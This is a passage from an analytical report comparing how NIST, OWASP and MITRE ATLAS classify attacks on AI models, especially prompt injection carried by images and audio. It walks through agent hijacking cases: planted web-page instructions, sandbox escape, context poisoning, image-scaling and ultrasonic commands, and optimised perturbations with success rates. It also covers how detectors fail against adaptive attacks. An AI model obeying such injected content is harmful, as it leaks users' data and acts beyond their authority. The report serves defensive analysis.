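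Misinformation, by contrast, may have the advantage of being easier to spot. A false answer is often visible to the person who receives it, and sometimes to the public, whereas a hidden instruction is designed to escape notice. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two risks.

Images and audio offer a way to test OWASP's explanation that defences keep the count of injections down. If this is right, injections should turn up more often where defences are weak. Invicti calls injection through images, audio and video "mostly undefended" in the same article that credits defences for the low count. Both statements can be true if attackers still mostly use text, which is easier to write and test. Otherwise, we would expect many injections through other media, unless people aren't recording them. A count by modality would help decide between these explanations, but the LLM01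 label doesn't provide one.

For text, better defences and poor records probably both contribute to the low count. For images and audio, better defences are a weak explanation, and a lack of attacks or poor recording seems more likely. OWASP still had good reason to keep prompt injection first, because the argument that a model cannot separate data from instructions doesn't depend on how many attacks are recorded in a database.

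### When the model is an actor

OWASP now divides AI risks between two lists. The LLM Top 10 covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. OWASP refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications when the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. According to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?*, the first edition of that list appeared on 9 December 2025.

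The recruiter's model is a component if it only reads a scanned CV and returns a score, but an actor if it can also send email and remember earlier candidates. The model processes the same hidden line in the same way in both cases, so the relevant list depends on what the recruiter has connected to the model.

OWASP's two lists overlap. Excessive Agency, third on the component list, covers tools and permissions, and OWASP says it rose because the damage is occurring in agents. The Prompt Injection entry also discusses agents. One of its examples, quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), involves text planted in a support ticket or feedback form. The user's model reads the text and acts under its own elevated credentials, so it can copy data that the attacker could not have reached directly. OWASP advises people to read both lists, and Respan notes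 that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two.

Many agents work through images. An agent that operates a computer may take a screenshot, decide where to click and then take another screenshot. Anything an attacker can display on the screen therefore becomes input to a model that can act. One OWASP list covers this kind of visual attack under Prompt Injection, but the agent's developer would need the other list for the consequences.

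Some remedies apply on both sides of the boundary. Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, recommends read-only tools, access limited to what the user is allowed to do, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson also works for a security company, Exabeam, and suggests reading his advice with both roles in mind. The measures are conventional, though, and none depends on a particular product.

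### Links to nine other frameworks

The 2025 edition had links to other frameworks in each entry. OWASP has replaced these with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti lists:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' methods against conventional systems) and CWE
- NIST's Generative AI Profile and AI Risk Management Framework
- OWASP's Agentic Top 10, its guide to data security for generative AI, and its AI Vulnerability Scoring System
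- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy is not among the nine. A team with a finding labelled LLM01 must therefore decide for itself whether the finding is direct or indirect prompt injection in NIST's terms, and which of the attacker's goals applies. In September, OWASP (2026) announced the release of a separate "crosswalk" between its AI guidance and other security, risk and compliance frameworks.

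The appendix names the version of each framework it uses. This makes its links more reliable than an undated reference to "ATLAS" or "CWE", but someone has to recheck them whenever a framework changes. The mapping also starts from OWASP's ten categories, so the scanned CV and the spoken one both fall under LLM01 and map to the same entries in the other frameworks. A team that wants to distinguish them has to record the modality separately before using the appendix.

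## How does MITRE ATLAS record an attack, and what does it leave out?

MITRE records an attack in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as a series of steps, whereas NIST and OWASP assign it to a class. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional systems, according to the project description copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

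A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step of an attack, and a technique is the method for reaching it. The ATLAS matrix has a column for each tactic, with its techniques listed underneath, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Case studies break particular attacks into steps and list a tactic and a technique for each.

Data release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) and Exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Model Access ranges from knowing a model's internals to reaching the place where its sensors collect data. AI Attack Staging covers preparing the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

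The scanned CV with a hidden instruction to email out the other applicants' CVs could go under any of three OWASP labels. In ATLAS, an analyst would record that the candidate hid a prompt (LLM Prompt Obfuscation), that the recruiter's assistant read it (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect), and that the assistant then sent the files out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). Each label covers a different step, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

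The tactic also records the attacker's purpose, which NIST's number for prompt injection leaves out. MITRE notes, for example, that an attacker may jailbreak a model to get past its guardrails (Defense Evasion) or to use its tools for their own ends (Privilege Escalation).

Published counts of the techniques differ, mainly because ATLAS has grown quickly. In the table below, the figures for 2021 and September 2025 come from MITRE (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The next rows come from two security vendors, Vectra AI (*MITRE ATLAS explained*) and ThreatConnect (*CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*), and the May 2026 figures come from a data file by MITRE (2026).

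| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 5.5.0 (early 2026) | 16 | 97 | 58 | – |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | – | – |

MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so any count soon goes out of date. The identifiers last longer than OWASP's list positions. When MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in 2025, the entry kept its number, AML.T0053. But the numbering has gaps, such as T0019 and T0058, presumably where MITRE has merged or withdrawn entries. A record that cites ATLAS should therefore also give the release.

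### How MITRE grades the evidence

Since release 5.0.0, each technique has had a maturity label, which MITRE defines by the evidence behind the technique's use:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise by a red team (testers who play the attacker).
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

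MITRE grades Craft Adversarial Data, which covers inputs altered to fool a model, as Realized. Its sub-technique Manual Modification, where the attacker works by trial and error, is also Realized, but White-Box Optimization, where the attacker calculates the best changes, is only Demonstrated. So MITRE has evidence of real attackers fooling models with manual changes, but apparently not with the calculated pixel changes that NIST describes under evasion.

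ATLAS rates direct prompt injection as Realized and indirect prompt injection as only Demonstrated. These ratings are consistent with the low count of injections in OWASP's records but don't explain it.

MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and graded it Feasible, the lowest maturity level. That grade looks wrong, because the same entry cites a long list of reported frauds, including a video call with a fake finance chief that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The reason may be that the definition of Realized requires an incident that targets an AI system, and these scams targeted people. But ordinary phishing targets people too, and MITRE grades it Realized. A security team that filters the matrix by maturity would wrongly conclude that deepfake phishing is still confined to research.

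### One attack, step by step

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices, where it can carry out tasks without constant supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of four attacks on it, all from the previous two and a half weeks:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. He read stored credentials from a configuration file, then used chat prompts to gain full control of the container (the isolated environment) where the agent ran.
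- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users can download, and showed that it could run any code on the user's machine.
- A researcher built a link that took over the computer after one click. It changed OpenClaw's settings, turned off the request for the user's confirmation and broke out of the sandbox.
- The security company HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page and turned the agent into a remote-controlled tool.

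Matched to ATLAS entries, HiddenLayer's attack looks roughly like this:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the attacker's web page | Initial Access | Drive-by Compromise |
| Text on the page imitates OpenClaw's control tokens, and the model obeys it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The model calls a tool that can run any command | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
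| A script adds the attacker's instructions to future system prompts | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| The attacker sends new orders from a remote server | Command and Control | AI Agent |

NIST's taxonomy would class all this as indirect prompt injection. The sequence is more useful to a defender because it shows several points where the attack can be stopped. MITRE recommends restricting the agent's tools when it handles untrusted data, protecting its memory, and requiring human approval for its actions. For malicious links, changed configurations and sandbox escapes, MITRE listed the mitigations as still under investigation.

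MITRE combined the four attacks into a graph and found that they shared direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Looking for shared steps is a sensible way to decide what to defend first, but four cases is a small sample, and security researchers carried out all of them. PromptRiskDB, which mirrors ATLAS case records, labels the case of the exposed control panels an "exercise" and lists ten steps using ten techniques. The graph therefore shows what researchers tried in OpenClaw's early days, and criminals may prefer other methods.

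Recording every step also gives analysts more to disagree about. In the fourth row of the table, an analyst could equally well choose Modify AI Agent Configuration, since MITRE's description of that technique includes changes to the system prompt. MITRE's own names also seem to vary. The technique called "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" in its OpenClaw report appears to be the one listed in the catalogue as "Prompt Infiltration".

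Still, developers find the format usable. OpenClaw's community has based its draft security plan on ATLAS, in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*.

OpenClaw can speak and listen, but the four attacks used text, links and code. None depended on sound or images, so they don't show how MITRE would record a spoken injection.

### Where images, audio and video appear

Each technique in ATLAS has fields for its name, description, dates, maturity and platform. The platform can be predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", which covers conventional computer systems. There is no field for modality, and MITRE mentions media only in the descriptions. The main entries that do so are:

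| Technique | How media are involved | Platform | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | The model reads text or multimedia that contains the attacker's prompt | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | The attacker hides a prompt in an image's pixels, or in the metadata of an image or audio file | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
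| Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) | The attacker alters an image so that a model misclassifies it | Predictive | Realized |
| Physical Countermeasures (T0008.003) | The attacker prints a confusing pattern on a T-shirt, or points a laser at a camera | Enterprise | Demonstrated |
| LLM Response Rendering (T0077) | A chat window loads an image from an address that contains private data | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
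| Generate Deepfakes (T0088) | The attacker makes fake images, video or audio | Predictive, Enterprise | Realized |
| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (T0052.001) | The attacker uses a cloned voice or a fake video call | Enterprise | Feasible |

The technique LLM Prompt Obfuscation comes closest to describing a multimodal attack, but it also covers text in the same colour as the background and text in an encoding such as base64. All of these share one number and one maturity grade, so the developer of a voice assistant can't tell from the grade "Demonstrated" whether anyone has demonstrated the technique with sound. If MITRE recorded modality separately, it could grade each medium on its own evidence.

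The jailbreak entry, T0054, is mostly about wording. None of the nine common strategies MITRE lists, such as role play, fictional framing and gradual escalation over several messages, requires an image or a recording. The entry refers to pictures only in its bibliography, which includes a survey of jailbreaks that also covers vision-language models. MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour, so a picture that does this would qualify.

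Altering such a picture would belong under Craft Adversarial Data. MITRE's description of that technique fits any modified input that has the effect the attacker wants, but the platform field lists only predictive AI. Someone who filters ATLAS for threats to a chat model would therefore miss the technique, much as a reader of NIST's generative index finds no entry for evasion. An ATLAS record can still hold both techniques, so an analyst who ignores the platform field can note the method as well as the result.

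For Generate Deepfakes, MITRE seems to list the target's platform, such as a predictive model that checks faces at a bank, rather than the generative AI the attacker uses to make the deepfake. The technique gives ATLAS an entry for the fake video of a politician, which fits none of OWASP's ten well. But the entry describes what the user did, so it doesn't help the generator's developer record that the system should have refused.

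Attackers' use of AI now also appears in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and recorded an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An analyst recording a crime committed with AI may have to choose between two MITRE catalogues or cite both. ATLAS makes this easier by linking many of its conventional techniques, including phishing, to their ATT&CK counterparts.

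### Why the new entries favour agents

Most recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. MITRE's September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, covering areas such as an agent's memory, configuration and tools. MITRE developed its new agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. In the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed five more, including stealing credentials through an agent's tools and using those tools to destroy data.

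One of the five, AI Agent Clickbait, is partly visual. An attacker designs a web page whose text, buttons or visual cues lead a browsing agent to click a link or copy malicious code. The attack might work both on an agent that reads the page's code and on one that looks at a screenshot. The two kinds of agent would need different defences, but ATLAS lists the technique under a single number.

Cunningham and Dotter credit MITRE's Secure AI project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and describe the expanded coverage of agents and language models as an accomplishment. The project's members include JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Such companies have good reason to worry about agents, since a hijacked agent with access to email and files can do much more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. A catalogue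 that depends on contributions will grow fastest in the areas where its contributors work, so the many entries on agents and few on sound are weak evidence about which attacks are more common.

### Should ATLAS wait for evidence?

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared ATLAS with other schemes and gave it a "No" for coverage of multimodal attacks, content safety, and multi-agent systems and tools. They also object that it relies on documented attacks instead of covering possible future ones and doesn't prescribe controls.

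Some of these ratings are too harsh. When the report came out in December 2025, ATLAS already had entries for deepfakes and for several attacks through agents' tools. That September it also had 26 mitigations, although these are suggestions, not a full set of controls. Chang and colleagues gave OWASP a "No" on multimodal attacks too, even though OWASP's list had discussed them under Prompt Injection since 2024. They seem to have been looking for dedicated categories, which Cisco's own rival scheme has. Their table gives that scheme a "Yes" in all seven rows.

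"Partial" would be a fairer rating for multimodal attacks. ATLAS describes several ways of using media in an attack, but has no consistent way to record modality, and the entries above don't distinguish an attack through one medium from an attack that needs two. Chang and colleagues' rating is more accurate for content safety. The External Harms entry in ATLAS has sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm, but doesn't divide harmful output into kinds such as hate speech or dangerous medical advice.

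More fundamentally, ATLAS covers only malicious acts. MITRE describes each tactic as something an adversary is doing or trying to do. If a language model hallucinates (makes things up) and recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name, and ATLAS includes techniques for finding and exploiting such hallucinations. But it has no entry for the misread medicine label, because no adversary is involved.

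The case for waiting for evidence is that defenders have limited time, while the number of imaginable attacks is practically endless. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK, the model for ATLAS, as "grounded in real-world observations", and this grounding is much of its value to a security team deciding what to fix first.

This is a good reason to leave out hypothetical attacks, but it doesn't justify the lack of a modality field. A technique only needs to have worked in research to count as Feasible, and researchers have demonstrated attacks through images, audio and video for years. MITRE already mentions these media in its descriptions, so it could add the field without admitting any new technique.

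ATLAS catalogues adversaries' behaviour, so it omits failures without an attacker even when they are well documented. That is a legitimate choice, and adding ordinary errors would make the step-by-step format less clear, because the format depends on someone pursuing a goal. But a hospital using ATLAS to plan its defences needs another scheme for the misread label.

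## Do existing categories hold an attack carried by an image or a sound?

NIST, OWASP and MITRE all mention images and recordings, but none includes the medium in an attack's label. The simplest test of whether this matters is an attack carried entirely by a single picture or recording. Such an attack is cross-modal because it enters through one modality and takes effect in another, as when a picture causes an assistant to send an email. Attacks that need several inputs at once raise a separate problem.

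An attacker can put readable instructions in an image or audio file, prepare the file so that instructions appear only when the system processes it, or make small, calculated changes to the file that steer the model without any words. A check that catches one of these three attacks may not work against another.

### Words in a picture, commands in a recording

The simplest case is a picture with writing in it. Current models read such writing well, but a filter that inspects only typed text misses it, as with the scanned CV. A developer can partly fix this by extracting the words from every image and filtering them too. A person who looks at the picture may also notice the words.

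Getting a model to obey words in an image is harder than getting it to read them. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates between 73% and 100% for 12 wordings in large coloured letters on photographs. But that test included no user request to compete with the injected one, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeat-After-Me*. They gave each model a real question about each of 100 document images, and counted an attack as successful only if the model called the exact tool the attacker wanted, with the right arguments. Under these conditions, instructions in ordinary language succeeded at most 18% of the time on three commercial models.

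Chen, Tsai and colleagues then had another language model revise the wording for up to 50 rounds, using the target's replies as feedback. After this, a single line at the top of the page triggered the tool call in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. To reach these rates, an attacker would need to practise on the same model with the user's own question. When the researchers used the finished wording with a different image and question, the rate fell to 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. These lower rates are probably closer to what an attacker who doesn't know the question could achieve, and they are still high for a system that can send emails.

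A recording can carry spoken commands in the same way, often underneath the user's own voice. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious commands into users' speech, without access to the models' internals, and played the result to 11 models that could call tools in a sandbox. On average, the models followed the malicious command in 49% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible, at 69%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers used a language model to help judge the outcomes, and they warn that it may be biased.

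That average covers ten very different methods. Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, and whispered ones only 6%. A user may hear the foreign command clearly without understanding it, so here the human check fails. The attacks also cut the share of users' own requests that the models completed correctly from 76% to 25%, so many victims would notice that something had gone wrong.

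A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean good security. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27% of the malicious commands, but it also completed only 42% of users' requests when nobody was attacking it.

### Instructions that appear during processing

Some files contain no readable instruction until the system processes them. The best-known demonstration is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The shrinking step computes each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who works out which method a system uses can alter the pixels with more weight so that the large picture looks harmless but the small one contains legible text.

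Trail of Bits made this work on six products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Gemini command-line tool. On the command-line tool, one picture led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's connection to outside services was set to approve every action automatically, which made the theft much easier. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but the company gives no success rates, so its reliability is unknown.

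The user had little chance of catching it. The command-line tool offered no preview, and Vertex AI Studio, another of the six, displayed the large picture instead of the one the model received. Software that extracts words from the uploaded file would probably miss the instruction too, because it also reads the large picture, but it could catch the instruction if the developer ran it after the shrinking step.

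One of the ten methods that Liu and colleagues tested is a close equivalent in sound. It moves a spoken command to frequencies above human hearing, so the user hears nothing, but the microphone's imperfections turn part of the signal back into speech. This method was the most effective of the ten, with an average success rate of 82%.

A processing trick can also work without any instruction. Some image files contain a standard picture and extra data for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which show a wider range of brightness. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes files that look different depending on whether the software uses the extra data. In one test, users asked agents to send emails, schedule events or choose products according to what an image showed. Four of the five agents acted on the attacker's version in all 120 cases, and the fifth did so in 95%.

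If the attacker's version only shows a different meeting date, the agent does what its user asked but uses the wrong information. The file works like one in an image-scaling attack, but it has the effect of a forged document. OWASP's definition of prompt injection may be broad enough to include this, but many analysts would call it deception or misinformation.

Checking for such files can be slow. In a separate test of content moderation, an agent called DSH resisted 82 of 120 attacks, largely by reassessing the images and inspecting the files' metadata. It took 7.8 minutes per case, compared with about one minute for the other four agents.

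### Changes with no words in them

An optimised attack needs no words in the file at any stage. Jain and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),\,Y_{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $X$ is the original picture or recording, and $F$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the output the attacker wants, $Y_{\text{target}}$. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small enough for people to overlook. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes reduce $L$ fastest and repeat the calculation thousands of times.

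The encoder then produces slightly different vectors, and the language model continues the sequence towards the attacker's target. Text extraction finds nothing because the picture contains no hidden text. A preview doesn't help either, even if it shows the picture exactly as the model receives it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested this with sound. They attacked 13 audio models whose parameters they could access, using altered clips that were typically 15 seconds long. They made the alterations resemble a room's natural echo so that listeners would be unlikely to notice them. Because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would ask, they optimised each clip against 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. The attacks aimed, among other things, to make the model refuse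 the user's request, give false information or misuse tools, and their average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

The researchers then tried clips on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, without access to the deployed systems. The clips caused unauthorised tool use in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose only clips that had already worked on a related open model. But the agent with the 41% rate shared only an audio encoder with the model they had practised on, and its language model was different. Developers who build on an openly released encoder may therefore be letting attackers practise on part of their system.

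Optimised images have done worse when the attacker has no access to the target model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three methods of optimising an image on other models, and none triggered more than 10% of the tool calls they wanted. *AgentHijack* (2026), a study of visual patches that take over desktop agents, also limits its conclusion to patches trained against the target model and the software that interprets its output. These results don't show that sound is easier to attack through than images, because Chen, Wang and colleagues developed their attacks on near-copies of two of the three commercial agents, while Chen, Tsai and colleagues used smaller or unrelated models.

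Defences designed for text do little against these attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues put examples of injections in the model's prompt as a warning, and the attacks' success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When they asked the model to check its own reply against the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks.

A detector that examined how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% once the attacker adjusted the clips to avoid it. Image detectors show a similar gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which some detectors caught explicit instructions but largely missed imperceptible changes to the image.

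### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers know far more about attacks that use images than about those that use sound or video. A March 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues lists 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models. Of these, 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio, and only four specifically target video. The survey excludes preprints, so it may undercount the newest work on audio, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it fully.

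These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, so we can't infer from them how often criminals use each medium. They do affect how much trust a category deserves, because if a scheme's publisher checks its entries against the literature, most of the test cases will be pictures. A category's problems with sound could then go unnoticed for years.

The survey gives more reassurance that the attacks are realistic. In 36 of the 65 works, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model (a "black-box" attack), while 16 assume full access, four assume partial access, and nine mix several levels. But black-box attacks vary widely. An attacker who can send a model 32 candidate wordings in each of 50 rounds, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues did, has an advantage over one who can send only a single invoice.

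### One invoice in three schemes

Suppose a company's email assistant reads incoming invoices. One arrives as an image that contains, in pale grey text under the total, an instruction to forward the user's private mail to an outside address. When the user asks for the amount due, the assistant gives the right amount and also forwards the mail.

The theft is harder to spot because the answer is correct. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call such attacks "task preserving" in *The Devil is in the Context*, and note that a correct response doesn't rule out unauthorised side effects.

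The table lists the labels for this invoice and for a second version in which the attacker replaces the pale text with an optimised perturbation.

| Scheme | Pale hidden text | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (.015), under privacy compromises (.03) | Indirect prompt injection again, or evasion (.022) from the predictive half |
| OWASP | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02), Excessive Agency (LLM03) | The same three |
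| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Obfuscation, then LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Craft Adversarial Data, then (arguably) LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, then the same exfiltration |

All three schemes meet the coverage criterion for the pale text. None of the labels mentions that the attack came in an image.

The invoice fits the categories less well on exclusivity. Three OWASP labels apply to it, the same three as for the scanned CV with instructions for an assistant to forward other applicants' files. NIST comes closer to a single label, though an analyst could also defend "compromising connected resources" (.039), since the mailbox is connected to the model. The ATLAS labels again apply to successive steps of the attack.

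The labels help limit the damage, since "Excessive Agency" points fairly directly to removing the assistant's permission to send mail. But they don't identify the right detector. If the attacker had used image scaling instead of pale text, the invoice would have received the same labels in every scheme. A developer who responded to the pale-text attack by extracting text from uploaded files could mark the problem as fixed and still be exposed to the image-scaling attack.

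Two analysts would probably both choose LLM01, NIST's indirect prompt injection and the matching step in ATLAS, because a written instruction from a third party is the standard example of all three. They are more likely to disagree about how many secondary labels to add.

LLM01 and the ATLAS numbers have been more stable than the lower positions on OWASP's list. An attack that fits the current NIST label may soon fit a second one too, because an assistant that reads invoices and sends mail is an agent, and the draft successor indexes attacks on agents.

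### The same theft without the hidden text

The optimised invoice causes the same harm, since the assistant has the same unnecessary permission and sends the same private mail to the same address. OWASP's labels therefore still apply, particularly since an injection need not be human-readable under the 2026 edition.

In ATLAS, the attacker's preparation changes from hiding a prompt to crafting adversarial data, which first requires a copy of the model or a closely related one. These extra steps help a defender, who learns from them that the attack took more skill and access.

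The label is most open to dispute in NIST's scheme. The attack is still an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy if classified by purpose, but it is evasion if classified by method, although NIST wrote that entry for predictive models. The attacker's knowledge has also changed from almost none to a great deal. Knowledge is one of NIST's five axes, but the identifier .015 doesn't record it.

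Researchers don't agree on the answer either. Chen, Wang and colleagues call their altered recordings prompt injection and argue that they aren't a simple extension of older adversarial examples. The older attacks change which class a model assigns to an input, whereas the recordings have to steer an open-ended reply while someone else controls the rest of the input.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), by contrast, classifies a written or spoken prompt injection by its words, whatever medium carries it, and leaves out perturbations that contain no readable instruction. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide from the Top 10, lists evasion ("bypassing decisions") and prompt injection ("manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems") as different threats. By OWASP's descriptions the optimised invoice is an injection, but an analyst who classifies attacks by technique might still call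 it evasion.

In Chen, Wang and colleagues' attack, an altered sound causes the model to write the attacker's instruction into its own reply and then act on it. The instruction does exist in words, though in the output rather than the file, which is a good reason to keep calling the attack an injection. A perturbation that only makes the assistant misread £500 as £50 involves no instruction anywhere, so "evasion" seems the better word, even though the model is generative.

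Coverage hardly changes when an attack uses a perturbation instead of hidden text, since every scheme has some category for it. The change mainly reduces agreement on which category applies. That makes the schemes less useful, because "injection" and "evasion" lead readers to different defences.

### A new label, or a note about the medium?

There is a strong case for treating these attacks as ordinary prompt injection, because they exploit the same lack of separation between data and instructions, and the most dependable remedy is the same for every medium. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads and showing users what the model receives. But it considers general protections against harmful injections the strongest defence, in particular a rule that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This rule would stop the mail in both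 versions of the invoice, provided the user reads the request before deciding whether to approve it.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues make this argument more formally. They describe indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, and include a dimension only if it captures something the others don't and changes which defences work. Modality isn't one of the nine, but two of them partly overlap with it: whether the user can see the injected instruction, and whether a reviewer could understand it once exposed. Pale text in an image and an invisible comment in a web page both count as hidden but understandable, and the remedy for both begins with exposing what the model receives.

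Those two dimensions work less well for an optimised perturbation. A reviewer can look at the altered image without finding an instruction, and no translation or decoding would produce one. The nearest category is "transformation required", but Chang, Nikolić and colleagues illustrate it with encoded text, which would suggest looking for something to decode.

The case for a separate label depends on the defences, and the audio experiment provides some of the best evidence. Liu and colleagues built a defence that splits a recording into separate voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker, and blocks a second voice that seems to be giving a command. It cut the success rate of one high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%, and that of the ultrasonic attack described above from 82% to 34%. Prompt-level defences did less, because they act only after the model has received the mixed sound.

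This defence has no equivalent for typed text, and its drawbacks are also specific to sound. On ordinary recordings with background noise, it raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of cases on buses, in parks and in traffic, but in 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A team deciding whether to install it needs to know that its problem is audio, and can't learn that from the label "indirect prompt injection".

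A defender who tests only one medium can miss attacks that combine two. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw, the assistant on which MITRE investigated early attacks. They simulated an OpenClaw agent in a public chat channel, with its built-in warnings against injected instructions. Typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even after repeated revision, but a typed message combined with an optimised line of text in an image succeeded in 90% of cases.

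The comparison doesn't show the effect of the medium alone, because the two attacks also used different wording strategies. In their other tests, plain instructions in images often failed, perhaps because models tend to treat text in a picture as content to describe. Still, a company that had tested only typed messages would have concluded that this agent was safe.

Some publishers have gone further and created a category for multimodal attacks. Cisco's framework, by Chang, Saade and colleagues, lists "Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation" beside direct and indirect prompt injection, with narrower entries for images, audio and video. The invoice attack belongs to two of these categories because it is both indirect and multimodal.

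Another objection to sorting attacks by medium is that "image" is too coarse a category to identify a defence. Pale text, text that appears only when the image is resized, and an optimised perturbation are all images, but extracting words from the uploaded file may catch only the pale text. An ultrasonic command resembles the resized image in that a check on the original misses an instruction that only processing reveals. A developer needs to know the stage at which the instruction becomes readable to decide where to put the check, and the medium to decide what kind of check to use.

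The better choice is therefore to keep the existing category and record both facts beside it. For the invoice, an analyst could enter "indirect prompt injection", then add "image" and one of "readable on arrival", "readable after processing" or "never readable". The analyst would mark the optimised version "never readable" whether they called it injection or evasion, so a developer searching the records for attacks that text extraction can't catch would find it either way.

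## What happens when no single input is harmful?

In a combined-input failure, each input is acceptable alone, and the harm arises only when the model processes them together. Checking each input separately would therefore miss the problem, even though a good enough check could in principle catch an attack contained in a single image or recording.

### Two safe inputs, one dangerous answer

Suppose someone photographs a chlorine-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks a model, "How much of each of these should I mix together?" Neither the photograph nor the question is harmful on its own. But mixing the two products releases toxic chlorine gas, so a model that reads the labels and gives an amount for each puts the user in danger. This example adapts a case from *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), in which the user asks the model to follow the instructions on both labels.

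Call the text $t$ and the image $i$. If a text check passes $t$ and an image check passes $i$, it does not follow that the pair $(t, i)$ is safe. Improving the two checks doesn't help, as four pairs are enough to show:

| | Photo of flour and sugar | Photo of disinfectant and toilet cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these is cheaper?" | Safe | Safe |
| "How much of each of these should I mix together?" | Safe | Dangerous |

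To allow the three safe pairs, a developer has to let both questions pass the text check and both photographs pass the image check, which also lets the dangerous pair through. Separate checks can stop that pair only by always blocking the question about mixing or the photograph of cleaning products.

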